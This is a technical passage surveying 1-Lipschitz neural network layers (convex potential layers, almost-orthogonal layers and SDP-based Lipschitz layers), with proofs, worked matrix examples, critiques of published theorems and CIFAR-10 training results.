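with f convex and A skew-symmetric. The symmetric part of the Jacobian is then minus the Hessian of f (its matrix of second derivatives), which is negative semidefinite because f is convex. They restrict the skew-symmetric part to a linear map because a twice-differentiable function whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric everywhere has to be linear. In the published version, Meunier and colleagues leave open how many functions flows of this kind can express.

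The two terms need different discretizations. An Euler step with the skew-symmetric term turns the difference d between two points into d + Ad, which has squared length ‖d‖² + ‖Ad‖², so the points move apart. The midpoint rule instead evaluates the term halfway between the old and new points, which makes the step the Cayley transform (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2). Solving the equation exactly gives a matrix exponential. The flow thus leads to both methods for enforcing WᵀW = I that the semidefinite condition does not provide.

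For the gradient term, an Euler step is enough if it is not too long. Suppose that ∇f has Lipschitz constant L, and let g = ∇f(x) − ∇f(y) and d = x − y. For convex f, a standard inequality is ‖g‖² ≤ L·dᵀg. A step of length h turns d into d − hg, and

‖d − hg‖² = ‖d‖² − 2h·dᵀg + h²‖g‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − h(2/L − h)‖g‖².

For 0 ≤ h ≤ 2/L, the last expression is at most ‖d‖². The upper limit on h comes from discretizing the flow. For f(x) = Lx²/2 on the real line, the exact flow multiplies x by e^(−Lh), which is a contraction for every h > 0. The Euler step multiplies x by 1 − hL, which is below −1 when h > 2/L. An implicit step, which evaluates the gradient at the new point, has no such limit, but each step requires solving an optimization problem. Meunier and colleagues dropped the idea because training took too long.

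To turn the step into a layer, they use the convex function with gradient Wσ(Wᵀx + b). The Lipschitz constant of this gradient is at most ‖W‖², so the longest step that the argument allows gives

x ↦ x − (2/‖W‖²)Wσ(Wᵀx + b),

the residual form with T = ‖W‖²I. With one ReLU neuron and zero bias, this layer reflects every point with wᵀx > 0 across the hyperplane wᵀx = 0 and leaves all other points where they are. To change the dimension between layers, Meunier and colleagues add channels by padding with zeros and remove coordinates by dropping them, both of which are 1-Lipschitz operations.

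They trained networks of up to 1,000 such layers without batch normalization or gradient clipping, but the extra depth did not improve accuracy. They also combined both parts of the flow by placing a CPL after each orthogonal layer. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of a network based on the exponential from 77.1% to 71.1% and raised the accuracy of a Cayley network only slightly, from 74.6% to 74.9%. The full flow is therefore a good way to derive layers, but using both parts in one network brought no clear improvement.

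### The convex potential for a general T

For a general T, the potential is the sum of the neurons' terms, each divided by the corresponding diagonal entry of T. The condition WᵀW ⪯ T limits the potential's curvature to 1 in every direction, and the residual form is a gradient step on it with step size 2.

CPL divides all terms by the same number, which must be large enough for the most curved direction. Take W = diag(10, 1), zero biases and ReLU. With T = 100I, the layer maps the first coordinate to −|x₁| but barely changes the second, which becomes x₂ − 0.02·ReLU(x₂). With T = diag(100, 1), it maps both coordinates to minus their absolute values. Spectral normalization has the same weakness because it multiplies the second coordinate by only 0.1. A network can compensate by learning a W whose columns are closer in size, but this is unnecessary when the diagonal entries of T can differ.

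Every smooth 1-Lipschitz map with a symmetric Jacobian is a gradient step on a convex function. The Jacobian J of such a map h has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so (I − J)/2 has eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Hence (x − h(x))/2 is the gradient of a convex function f with curvature at most 1, and h(x) = x − 2∇f(x) is a gradient step of length 2 on f.

A stack of residual layers need not have a symmetric Jacobian, since the product of two reflections is a rotation. Linear gradient steps can produce any n × n matrix M with norm at most 1, so Meunier and colleagues are mistaken in stating that some linear 1-Lipschitz maps cannot be produced this way at any depth. M has a polar decomposition M = QP, where Q is orthogonal and P is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Q is a product of at most n reflections, which are symmetric and have norm 1, so n + 1 gradient steps are enough to produce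 M. On a bounded set of inputs, a ReLU layer in residual form can reproduce each step up to a constant shift if its biases are large enough to keep all neurons active.

### Residual partners

Araujo and colleagues describe CPL as the "residual version" of spectral normalization because the two differ only in which part of the theorem they use. Switching parts also turns other linear layers into residual ones. For almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), each entry of T is the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of WᵀW.

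| T | Linear form | Residual form |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖²I | Spectral normalization | CPL |
| I, with WᵀW = I | Orthogonal layer | x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b) |
| Absolute row sums of WᵀW | AOL | x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b) |

Araujo and colleagues expect CPL to suffer less from vanishing gradients than spectral normalization. The example matrix supports this. Where both neurons are active, CPL keeps 7/9 of the length of (1, −1), compared with 1/3 for spectral normalization. After ten such layers, 8% would remain with CPL and 0.002% with spectral normalization. But the comparison depends on the singular values. In a direction whose singular value is r times the largest one, spectral normalization keeps a fraction r of the length, and CPL with all neurons active keeps |1 − 2r²|. CPL therefore keeps more if r is below ½ and less if r is between ½ and 1. At r = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 it keeps nothing. Inactive neurons favour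 CPL, because a linear layer followed by ReLU passes nothing on through an inactive neuron, while a residual layer whose neurons are all inactive returns its input unchanged.

With ReLU, the Jacobian of an orthogonal layer's residual partner preserves the length of every vector. The Jacobian is I − 2WDWᵀ, where D marks the active neurons. Since the columns of W are orthonormal, WDWᵀ is a projection, so the Jacobian reverses the directions WDWᵀ projects onto and keeps the perpendicular ones. Ordinary orthogonal layers need a sorting activation such as MaxMin to preserve length, because ReLU discards the signal at inactive neurons. The residual partner doesn't need one, but training must still keep WᵀW equal to I. The partner of AOL avoids that requirement and needs no power iteration, and Araujo and colleagues developed it further into their own layers.

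### What the approximation theorems cover

The first approximation theorem of Murari and colleagues, for ReLU residual networks of any width and depth, also has a constructive proof. Every continuous piecewise affine function is a maximum of minima of affine functions, and if it is 1-Lipschitz, the gradients of these affine functions have length at most 1. An initial linear map computes all the affine functions at once. Each residual layer then compares pairs of values and puts the larger one in one coordinate and the smaller one in the other, until a single coordinate holds the result. The network reproduces the function exactly. If there are k minima, each of at most l affine functions, k + l − 2 layers are enough.

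Each comparison uses one neuron with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2, and comparisons in the same layer involve different coordinates. The columns of W are therefore orthonormal, so all three rows of the table give T = I. The theorem holds for all three residual forms and gives no reason to prefer one choice of T over another. One choice can be better only if it represents a function in fewer layers or makes the function easier to find by training.

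The initial map need not be 1-Lipschitz. For instance, to compute |x| as the maximum of x and −x, the construction starts from the map x ↦ (x, −x), which has norm √2, although the final function is 1-Lipschitz. Designers usually limit the norm of the initial map to 1, a case that Murari and colleagues say their theory does not cover. The function |x| does not rule out extending the theory to this case, because a single residual layer computes −|x|. Murari and colleagues suggest leaving the map unconstrained and penalizing gradients longer than 1 at sampled points. This is not enough for robustness certificates, because a penalty at sampled points proves no bound elsewhere.

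Their second theorem, which does limit the norms of the linear maps, needs a width of only d + 3, where d is the input dimension. The network keeps a copy of the input, computes the affine functions one at a time, and uses the three extra coordinates for the current comparison and a running maximum. The linear maps between the residual layers may stretch the whole vector, for instance when they copy part of it. Their norm limits ensure only that each of the three extra coordinates, and the block that holds the copy of the input, remains a 1-Lipschitz function of the original input. The last step combines all coordinates with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so the output is 1-Lipschitz.

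A network can therefore be 1-Lipschitz even if some of its layers are not. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) also uses this fact, in blocks that apply a flow that may expand distances, then one that contracts them. Suppose the first flow expands distances at a rate of at most L for a time t₁, and the second contracts them at a rate of at least μ for a time t₂. The combined flow is then 1-Lipschitz if μt₂ ≥ Lt₁.

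Both theorems by Murari and colleagues concern functions with one output, but a classifier needs a score for each class. The researchers extend the first theorem to several outputs, but the approximating networks may then not be 1-Lipschitz. Using a separate single-output network for each class avoids this problem, but the difference between two class scores can then change by up to 2‖δ‖ under a perturbation δ. A margin m therefore certifies a radius of m/2, which is 29% smaller than the m/√2 certified for a 1-Lipschitz network with several outputs.

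## Almost-orthogonal layers and the row-sum choice of T

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) set each diagonal entry of T to the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of WᵀW, and need neither power iteration nor a matrix inverse. This T is admissible for every W, including the intermediate ones during training.

### A rescaling for each column

In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) wanted a rescaling that works for almost any layer, as spectral normalization does, but makes the layer nearly orthogonal without the computation that exact orthogonality requires. They also point out that rescaling the weights only after training works badly, because the network's outputs shrink by the product of all the scale factors. The rescaling has to be part of the network during training so that the optimizer can find weights that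 lose little from it.

They divide column i of W by the square root of

T_ii = Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij

and prove that the resulting matrix V has norm at most 1. The proof uses only the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b². For any symmetric matrix M and any vector u,

uᵀMu ≤ Σ_ij |M_ij||u_i||u_j| ≤ Σ_ij ½|M_ij|(u_i² + u_j²) = Σ_i (Σ_j |M_ij|)u_i².

With M = WᵀW, the right-hand side is uᵀTu, so WᵀW ⪯ T.

If the columns of W are orthogonal, WᵀW is diagonal and equal to T, so the columns of V are orthonormal. AOL can therefore produce every matrix with orthonormal columns, although W is unconstrained. If the columns of W are not orthogonal, their inner products enlarge T and the layer shrinks its input more. After training, one can compute V once and store it, so prediction takes no longer than with an ordinary linear layer.

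### The formula for convolutions

A convolution is also a linear map, but its Gram matrix is very large. For an input of 8 × 8 pixels with 192 channels, W has 12,288 columns and WᵀW has about 151 million entries. Most of them are repetitions or zeros. The inner product of two columns depends only on their channels and on the offset between their pixels, and it is zero if the offset is too large for the kernel to cover both pixels. A k × k kernel leaves (2k − 1)² possible offsets. Prach and Lampert can therefore use one value of T for each input channel c:

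T_c = Σ_offsets Σ_a |Σ_b P_ab ⋆ P_cb|.

Here P_ab is the kernel from input channel a to output channel b, and ⋆ shifts one kernel by the offset, multiplies the overlapping entries and sums the products. For a 3 × 3 kernel and 192 channels, the formula adds 25 × 192² = 921,600 absolute values, regardless of image size. Standard software can compute these values by convolving the kernel with itself.

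Pixels near the border have fewer neighbours, so their true row sums are smaller than T_c and the bound still holds. The proof assumes enough zero padding for every overlap between kernel and image to appear in the output. With less padding, the convolution produces a cropped version of that output, and cropping cannot increase the distance between two outputs. A similar proof works for circular padding.

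The earlier 3 × 3 kernel with nine entries of 1/3 shows the benefit of working with the convolution itself instead of the reshaped kernel. Its entries sum to 3, so T_c = 3² = 9 and AOL divides by 3, whereas normalizing the reshaped kernel would mean dividing by 1.

### Diagonal dominance

Araujo and colleagues derive the same result from diagonal dominance. Write g_ij for the entries of WᵀW. The off-diagonal entries of T − WᵀW are −g_ij, and each diagonal entry is the sum of |g_ij| over all j ≠ i. Every row therefore passes the dominance test with equality, and no diagonal entry is negative. That makes the matrix positive semidefinite, as one can also see by writing it out:

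xᵀ(T − WᵀW)x = Σ_(i<j) |g_ij|(x_i − s_ij x_j)², where s_ij is the sign of g_ij.

These squares are the difference between the two sides of 2ab ≤ a² + b² for each pair of columns, so this is Prach and Lampert's proof in another form.

AOL and spectral normalization give different T for the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The Gram matrix WᵀW has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). Its larger eigenvalue is 3 + √5 ≈ 5.24, so spectral normalization uses T ≈ 5.24·I. Its row sums are 6 and 4, so AOL uses T = diag(6, 4).

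Araujo and colleagues use the trace tr(I − VᵀV) to measure how far V is from having orthonormal columns. For a layer with n inputs, dividing this trace by n gives the share of squared length that the layer removes, averaged over all input directions.

| Choice of T | Diagonal entries | tr(I − VᵀV) | Average loss of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 5.24, 5.24 | 0.854 | 42.7% |
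| AOL | 6, 4 | 0.833 | 41.7% |
| Best diagonal T | 6.83, 3.41 | 0.828 | 41.4% |

Spectral normalization leaves the first column of V longer than the second, with squared lengths of 0.76 and 0.38. AOL brings the squared lengths closer, to 0.67 and 0.50, and the best T makes both 0.59. For any two columns at an angle θ, each diagonal entry of the best T is the squared length of the corresponding column of V times 1 + |cos θ|. The AOL choice always lies between spectral normalization and this optimum, so with two columns it never loses more than spectral normalization. If the columns have equal length, all three choices coincide.

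### In what sense AOL is optimal

AOL is not the best choice in the table, although Araujo and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that it is optimal. The theorem covers only those T for which T − WᵀW is diagonally dominant. The best T in the table does not meet this condition, because the second row of T − WᵀW is (−2, 1.41) and 1.41 is less than 2. Spectral normalization fails in the first row, which is (1.24, −2). In both cases T − WᵀW is still positive semidefinite, so both choices are admissible.

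Within that set the proof is short. The dominance test requires T_ii to be at least the i-th row sum, separately for each i. AOL takes the smallest permitted value in every row at once. Since

tr(I − VᵀV) = Σ_i (1 − g_ii/T_ii),

reducing any T_ii reduces the trace (or leaves it unchanged, if the column is zero), and AOL attains the minimum. The dominance test removes the usual trade-off between the entries of T by ignoring the solutions that depend on it.

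Theorem 2 makes the same claim for the Frobenius norm of I − VᵀV, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The published proof wrongly states that no squared entry of I − VᵀV can decrease when T grows. This is true only on the diagonal. In the example, doubling T = diag(6, 4) changes the off-diagonal entry from −0.41 to −0.20.

The claim itself is correct, and another argument proves it. The derivative of the squared norm with respect to 1/T_ii is twice the i-th diagonal entry of

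WᵀWT⁻¹WᵀW − WᵀW.

For admissible T, WT⁻¹Wᵀ = VVᵀ ⪯ I, so WT⁻¹Wᵀ − I is negative semidefinite and its diagonal entries are at most zero. Lowering T_ii while keeping T admissible therefore never increases the norm of WT⁻¹Wᵀ − I.

Araujo and colleagues offer the theorem to explain how AOL produces almost-orthogonal weights. But the theorem compares choices of T for a fixed W, so it cannot predict how W will change during training. They also note that the dominance test may be too conservative, because the set of diagonally dominant matrices is typically much smaller than the set of positive semidefinite ones.

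### The cost of the dominance test

With three columns, AOL can be more conservative than spectral normalization. If the columns of W are three unit vectors in the plane at angles of 120 degrees to one another, each inner product is −½, so every row of the Gram matrix contains one 1 and two entries of −½. The eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so T = 1.5·I, which spectral normalization uses, is sufficient. The absolute row sums are 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so AOL takes T = 2·I.

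A linear map from three dimensions to two must send some direction to zero, here (1, 1, 1). The layer preserves the length of every vector perpendicular to that direction when T = 1.5·I, but multiplies it by √(1.5/2) ≈ 0.866 with AOL. AOL shrinks vectors more in the residual form. Where all three neurons are active, the Jacobian is −I for T = 1.5·I and −½I for AOL, so the AOL Jacobian halves the length of every vector.

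This loss occurs because the absolute values discard the signs of the inner products. Three vectors that point away from one another cannot all reinforce one another, but the row sums would be the same if all the inner products were +½. In that case the largest eigenvalue would be 2, and T = 2·I would be necessary.

Nor can AOL reach the better linear layer from different weights. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the columns of the layer with T = 1.5·I. A matrix that AOL rescales to this layer must have columns sᵢvᵢ with positive factors sᵢ, and the row-sum formula then requires

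sᵢ = Σ_j |vᵢᵀv_j|s_j.

Here |vᵢᵀv_j| is 2/3 for i = j and 1/3 otherwise. Adding the three equations gives s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = (4/3)(s₁ + s₂ + s₃), which is impossible for positive sᵢ. AOL therefore cannot spread the three inputs evenly over the plane, though it can still map three dimensions to two without unnecessary loss, for example by dropping one coordinate.

The possible loss grows with the number of columns n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an absolute row sum of WᵀW is at most √n times the Euclidean norm of the row, and hence at most √n·‖W‖². The norm of V therefore lies between n^(−1/4) and 1. For n = 8,192, the lower bound is about 0.105.

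*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* describes AOL as a compromise between spectral normalization and full orthogonalization that propagates gradients better than the former. It also warns that a loose bound on the norm over-constrains the layer and can weaken its robustness guarantee. The paper bounds norms with Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix by its Gram matrix and then takes the corresponding root of a simple norm. The bound is valid after any number of steps and converges to the spectral norm.

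The same idea can tighten AOL. Taking square roots preserves the semidefinite order, so if a diagonal matrix S satisfies (WᵀW)² ⪯ S, then WᵀW ⪯ S^(1/2). The diagonal entries of T can therefore be the square roots of the absolute row sums of (WᵀW)², or the fourth roots of those of (WᵀW)⁴. For the columns at 120 degrees, the entries fall from 2 to 1.73 and then to 1.61, approaching 1.5 as the power increases. The library *Orthogonium* includes a multi-step version of AOL based on AOL's similarity to Gram iteration, and its developers report that this version normalizes more tightly than the original.

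A tighter norm does not always bring the columns closer to orthonormal. In the example with two columns, AOL already gives V a norm of exactly 1. Using the squared Gram matrix changes T from diag(6, 4) to about diag(5.66, 4.47) and raises the trace from 0.833 to 0.846. Further steps move T towards ‖W‖²I and the trace towards 0.854, its value under spectral normalization.

*Orthogonium* also uses AOL to normalize the weights of orthogonal convolutions based on the matrix exponential. The library computes the exponential iteratively and needs three or four iterations after this normalization, compared with six in the original method.

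### Orthogonality in trained networks

The loss in the 120-degree example matters only if trained layers have columns like these. Prach and Lampert argue that training leads to columns with little overlap. Overlap makes T larger than necessary and shrinks the network's outputs, which makes it harder to separate the scores of different classes, and their training loss penalizes small margins. The argument is plausible if 1-Lipschitz networks are hard to fit to their training data, and *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that fitting generally seems to be a bigger challenge for them than generalizing.

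To test the prediction, Prach and Lampert examined how close JᵀJ is to the identity for a trained layer with Jacobian J. The layer was a 3 × 3 convolution with 192 channels, the third in a network trained on CIFAR-10. In the central part of the matrix that they displayed, most diagonal entries were close to 1 and most others were very close to 0. They also trained a more conventional architecture once with AOL and once with ordinary convolutions. The off-diagonal entries were again mostly negligible for the AOL layer, but not for the ordinary layer. A few pairs of columns in the AOL layer were clearly not orthogonal.

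The absolute values in T may explain this pattern of a few clear exceptions. For two columns of length 1 with inner product c, the trace distance is 2|c|/(1 + |c|), which is roughly proportional to |c| near zero and so has a kink there. The lasso penalty has the same kind of kink, and statisticians use it to set many coefficients exactly to zero while keeping a few large ones. A penalty proportional to c² would tend to leave many small overlaps.

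Prach and Lampert started the AOL networks from orthogonal weights. They initialized layers with equal input and output sizes so that the Jacobian was the identity, and gave all other layers random orthogonal columns. The measurements therefore show that training largely preserved orthogonality, but not that it makes arbitrary weights orthogonal. An experiment with overlapping initial columns would test whether it does.

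Their main architecture also allows every layer to have orthogonal columns, because none of its AOL layers has fewer outputs than inputs. The network reduces the dimension by dropping coordinates between layers. The more conventional architecture halves the number of values each time it lowers the image resolution, so the columns of those layers cannot all be orthogonal. On CIFAR-10 it classified 65.0% of test images correctly and certified 56.4% for perturbations up to 36/255. A variant that kept the number of values constant for as long as possible reached 68.4% and 60.3%. This fits the explanation, but the two networks also differ in their numbers of channels, so orthogonality may not be the only cause.

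### Signal decay with random initial weights

When the weights are independent and random, the columns overlap and AOL shrinks the signal severely. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, calculated how quickly the signal fades in a deep network. Kaiming initialization prevents such fading in ordinary ReLU networks by setting the variance of the random weights so that the variance of the signal stays the same from layer to layer. Adjusting the weight variance has no effect with AOL because, as with spectral normalization, the layer does not depend on the overall scale of W.

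The analysis assumes that all weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, that each linear layer feeds into a ReLU, and that there are no skip connections. (A further bound covers uniform and Laplace distributions.) For a wide layer with n inputs and n outputs and no biases, the formula that Juston and colleagues derive says that each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by approximately

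1/(2 + 1.6√n).

For n = 8,192, the factor is about 0.007, so only 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the variance remains after five layers. In their simulation of a network this wide, the signal did fade within a few layers.

Random biases can restore the variance of the outputs but not their information about the input. To restore a variance of 1 at this width, the biases must supply more than 99% of it, so almost nothing that reaches the deep layers depends on the input. Biases also do not appear in the gradient with respect to the input. Juston and colleagues found that gradients in a network of width 2,048 still vanished after they corrected the forward signal, and they left this problem open.

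The conclusion that deep 1-Lipschitz networks always decay to zero at initialization is too general. Part of the decay comes from ReLU, which halves the mean square of an input distributed symmetrically around zero. No row of a matrix with norm at most 1 can be longer than 1, so under these assumptions every 1-Lipschitz linear layer followed by ReLU at least halves the variance, even if the layer is orthogonal. Spectral normalization of a large square random matrix, followed by ReLU, multiplies the variance by about 1/8, because the norm of such a matrix is about twice the typical length of its rows. These factors do not depend on the width. The additional √n in the formula for AOL comes from the row sums, which add thousands of small overlaps as if none of them cancelled.

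The formula is also approximate, because it replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. It closely matched simulations of layers with ten times as many outputs as inputs. For a layer with a single output, however, its factor tends to π/4 ≈ 0.79 as the number of inputs grows, while the exact factor is ½ for any number of inputs. Juston and colleagues give the limit as ½, but only because they made an algebraic slip when simplifying their formula.

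Prach and Lampert avoided both causes of decay when they trained networks with 28 AOL layers. They started from orthogonal weights, which make AOL exact at initialization, and used MaxMin, which preserves length, instead of ReLU. The decay is therefore a reason not to initialize AOL with independent random weights, but it is little evidence about trained AOL layers, whose columns overlap much less.

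Juston and colleagues leave residual layers to future work. A rough calculation suggests that the same T shrinks small changes far less in those layers. When V is small, the Jacobian I − 2VDVᵀ is close to the identity, so a small change passes through the skip connection almost unaltered. At width 8,192 with half the neurons active, a residual layer removes just under 3% of the squared length of a small change. About 7% would remain after 100 layers, although each layer would initially change its input very little.

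## SDP-based Lipschitz layers and what their extra scaling adds

SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) use a weighted version of AOL's row sums. Araujo and colleagues give each neuron i a positive number q_i, which training adjusts along with the weights, and set

T_ii = Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij q_j/q_i.

The layer uses this T in the residual form x ↦ x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b). If all the q_i are equal, the diagonal entries of T are the unweighted row sums, and the layer is the residual counterpart of AOL.

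Araujo and colleagues also use the name SLL more broadly, for every layer that comes from a diagonal T with WᵀW ⪯ T, which makes CPL an SLL by definition. However, the networks they trained all use the formula, and they expected its extra variables q to make the layers more expressive. For ReLU networks, a change of variables shows that q adds no new layers.

### Gershgorin's circle theorem

Gershgorin's circle theorem locates the eigenvalues of a square matrix A from its entries. For each row i, draw a disc in the complex plane whose centre is A_ii and whose radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these discs. To prove it, suppose that Ax = λx and let x_i be the entry of x with the largest absolute value. Row i of the equation is

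(λ − A_ii)x_i = Σ_(j≠i) A_ij x_j.

Dividing by x_i gives each A_ij on the right a factor x_j/x_i of absolute value at most 1, so |λ − A_ii| is at most the radius.

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues, so only the part of each disc on the real line matters. The earlier matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) has a Gram matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). The theorem gives intervals from 2 to 6 and from 0 to 4. The eigenvalues are about 5.24 and 0.76, so the upper bound of 6 is valid but not exact.

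Rescaling can tighten the bound. Let Q be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/q_i. The matrix QAQ⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues and diagonal as A, but each entry A_ij becomes A_ij q_j/q_i, so the radii change. With q = (1, 0.618), the rescaled Gram matrix has rows (4, 1.24) and (3.24, 2). Both intervals now end at 5.24, the largest eigenvalue.

Theorem 3 of Araujo and colleagues applies this to T − WᵀW. The rescaling leaves T unchanged because T is diagonal, so the matrix becomes T − QWᵀWQ⁻¹. If this matrix is diagonally dominant with positive diagonal entries, none of its discs extends to the left of zero. The eigenvalues of T − WᵀW are then non-negative, so WᵀW ⪯ T. For a given q, the SLL formula gives the smallest T that meets the dominance condition.

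Taken literally, the theorem excludes a neuron whose column is orthogonal to all the others, because the corresponding diagonal entry of T − QWᵀWQ⁻¹ is then zero. The result still holds in that case, as an identity shows. With g_ij for the entries of WᵀW and s_ij for their signs,

xᵀ(T − WᵀW)x = Σ_(i<j) |g_ij|q_i q_j(x_i/q_i − s_ij x_j/q_j)².

No term on the right can be negative. With equal q_i, this is the sum of squares that proves the AOL bound.

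### What q changes when the weights are fixed

Only the ratios between the q_i matter, because multiplying all of them by the same number leaves T unchanged. With two neurons, T depends on the single ratio r = q₂/q₁. For the Gram matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 2),

T = diag(4 + 2r, 2 + 2/r).

Setting r = 0.618 gives ‖W‖²I, which spectral normalization and CPL use. Setting r = 1 gives AOL's diag(6, 4), and r = √2 gives diag(6.83, 3.41), the diagonal T that brings the columns of V closest to orthonormal by the trace measure. For every r, (T₁₁ − 4)(T₂₂ − 2) = 4, so T − WᵀW has determinant zero and lowering either entry of T would violate the condition. The formula therefore gives every admissible T with this property, while plain row sums give only one. For the other example matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), q = (2, 1) gives diag(7, 13), which is admissible but fails the unweighted dominance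 test.

A wider layer shows what q controls. Let the input have 100 coordinates. Neurons 1 to 100 each receive one coordinate with weight 1, and neuron 0 receives all of them with weight 0.1. Every column of W has length 1, and the column of neuron 0 has inner product 0.1 with each of the others. Set q₀ = r and all other q_i to 1. The formula gives

T₀₀ = 1 + 10/r and T_ii = 1 + r/10 for the other neurons.

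After scaling, the column of neuron 0 has squared length r/(r + 10), and every other column has squared length 10/(r + 10). With plain row sums, r = 1, so the column of neuron 0 keeps 9% of its squared length and the others keep 91%. With r = 10, every column keeps half. The two squared lengths always add up to 1, so increasing q for one neuron lengthens its column and shortens the columns of the neurons that overlap with it.

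In general, multiplying the formula by q_i turns it into the vector equation

Tq = |WᵀW|q,

where |WᵀW| contains the absolute values of the entries of WᵀW. If q is the leading eigenvector of |WᵀW|, every T_ii equals the largest eigenvalue μ of that matrix. (The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that this eigenvector has positive entries, unless the neurons fall into groups with no overlap between them.) No other q can make all the entries of T smaller than μ. To see this, suppose that every T_ii is at most t, so that |WᵀW|q ≤ tq in each coordinate. Taking the inner product of both sides with the leading eigenvector gives μ ≤ t. This q is therefore the best choice if the aim is to keep the largest entry of T small. It brings the formula as close as possible to CPL, which uses the smallest admissible multiple of the identity.

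### Rescaled weights do the same work as q

Araujo and colleagues optimize q together with W, so the relevant question is which layers the formula can produce over all weight matrices. Multiply column i of W by q_i and call the result W̃ = W·diag(q). The plain row sums of W̃ᵀW̃ are

T̃_ii = Σ_j q_i|g_ij|q_j = q_i²T_ii.

AOL divides column i of W̃ by √T̃_ii = q_i√T_ii. The factor q_i cancels, leaving column i of W divided by √T_ii, so both routes give the same scaled weight V. In the example with 101 neurons, making neuron 0's column ten times as long has the same effect as setting q₀ = 10.

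For linear layers, the formula with q produces exactly the same maps as AOL. Araujo and colleagues suggest that a linear layer with this T might improve on AOL. It can for a fixed W, as in the two-neuron example, but an AOL layer with different weights computes the same improved map.

The residual form with ReLU depends only on V and a rescaled bias, because the rest of T can be moved inside the ReLU. If W̃ replaces W and q_i b_i replaces each bias b_i, plain row sums give exactly the same function as the formula with q. Every ReLU network built from SLL layers therefore computes the same function as a network of the same size with every q_i equal to 1. This also holds for convolutions, because all positions in a channel share one q_i, so rescaling a column means rescaling that channel's kernel. Araujo and colleagues do not mention this equivalence.

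With tanh or sigmoid, q does let the layer represent more functions, because T also determines how soon each neuron saturates. Suppose that V has two overlapping columns of equal length. With plain row sums, this V requires T₁₁ = T₂₂, so both neurons must saturate at the same rate. With q, the same V allows any positive T₁₁ and T₂₂. In a layer with n overlapping neurons, q adds n − 1 degrees of freedom. The theorem of Araujo and colleagues allows tanh and sigmoid, but their experiments use only ReLU.

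Redundant parameters can still affect training. Changing q_i has the same effect as changing the length of column i and the size of its bias, so the optimizer adjusts these lengths in two ways at once. Training may then end at a different network, even though the set of possible networks is the same. The published tables don't compare networks with trained q to networks with q fixed at 1, so they cannot show that q improved accuracy.

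### SLL and CPL produce different sets of layers

Araujo and colleagues describe SLL as a generalization of CPL, which is true if the name SLL is used in its broad sense. The SLL formula itself generalizes CPL for two overlapping neurons, because some q always gives ‖W‖²I, but such a q does not always exist for larger layers.

The equivalence with plain row sums makes the comparison simple. A matrix V comes from the formula exactly when some vector s with positive entries satisfies

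|VᵀV|s = s.

This is the equation that determined which layers AOL can represent, with s_i = √T̃_ii. A positive eigenvector of a non-negative symmetric matrix always corresponds to its largest eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalue of |VᵀV| must be 1. CPL instead requires the largest eigenvalue of VᵀV itself to be 1, that is, ‖V‖ = 1.

Replacing the inner products with their absolute values can only raise the largest eigenvalue. For the three columns at 120 degrees, it rises from 1.5 to 2, so even the best q gives T = 2·I instead of CPL's 1.5·I. Choosing different weights does not help, because SLL can produce only the matrices V that AOL can, and this V is not one of them. With ReLU and biases that put the three switching lines in different places, the function determines V, because the Jacobian changes by −2v_iv_iᵀ when the input crosses the line where neuron i becomes active, and this change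 identifies v_i. Therefore, no SLL layer with three neurons computes the same function as this CPL layer.

SLL can also produce layers that CPL cannot. With T = 2·I, the same three columns give an SLL layer with ‖V‖² = ¾, whereas CPL's V always has norm 1, so neither set of layers contains the other. But since CPL can produce every V of norm exactly 1, all the layers that only SLL can produce have a smaller norm. SLL also cannot exactly produce some layers with orthogonal columns. If the columns of W are orthogonal, the off-diagonal entries g_ij are zero and q has no effect, so every column of V has length 1. SLL therefore cannot produce V = diag(1, ½), though it can come arbitrarily close if the columns are not quite orthogonal.

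So if SLL trains better than CPL, the reason is probably not that a single layer is more expressive. The formula does have a practical advantage, since it needs no power iteration. In his lecture notes, Hu attributes the good certified results of the current choices of T to how well they scale to deep networks. He lists the best choice of T as an open question and thinks other solutions may lead to more expressive layers.

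### The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Araujo and colleagues trained SLL networks in four sizes, using the architectures that Meunier and colleagues designed for CPL. Each network has convolutional SLL layers followed by dense ones.

| Size | Convolutional layers | Channels | Dense layers | Features per dense layer | Parameters | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 45 | 7 | 2,048 | 41 million | 20 s |
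| Medium | 30 | 60 | 10 | 2,048 | 78 million | 35 s |
| Large | 90 | 60 | 15 | 4,096 | 118 million | 55 s |
| X-Large | 120 | 70 | 15 | 4,096 | 236 million | 105 s |

The networks were trained for 1,000 epochs with the Adam optimizer, batches of 256 images, and a learning rate that rose to 0.01 and then fell. Training took about 29 hours for the largest SLL network. The largest CPL network, which has the same number of parameters, was slower, at 163 seconds per epoch. The small SLL network was also faster per epoch than two orthogonal networks with fewer parameters, one using the Cayley transform (30 seconds) and the other the matrix exponential (52 seconds). All results are averages over three runs.

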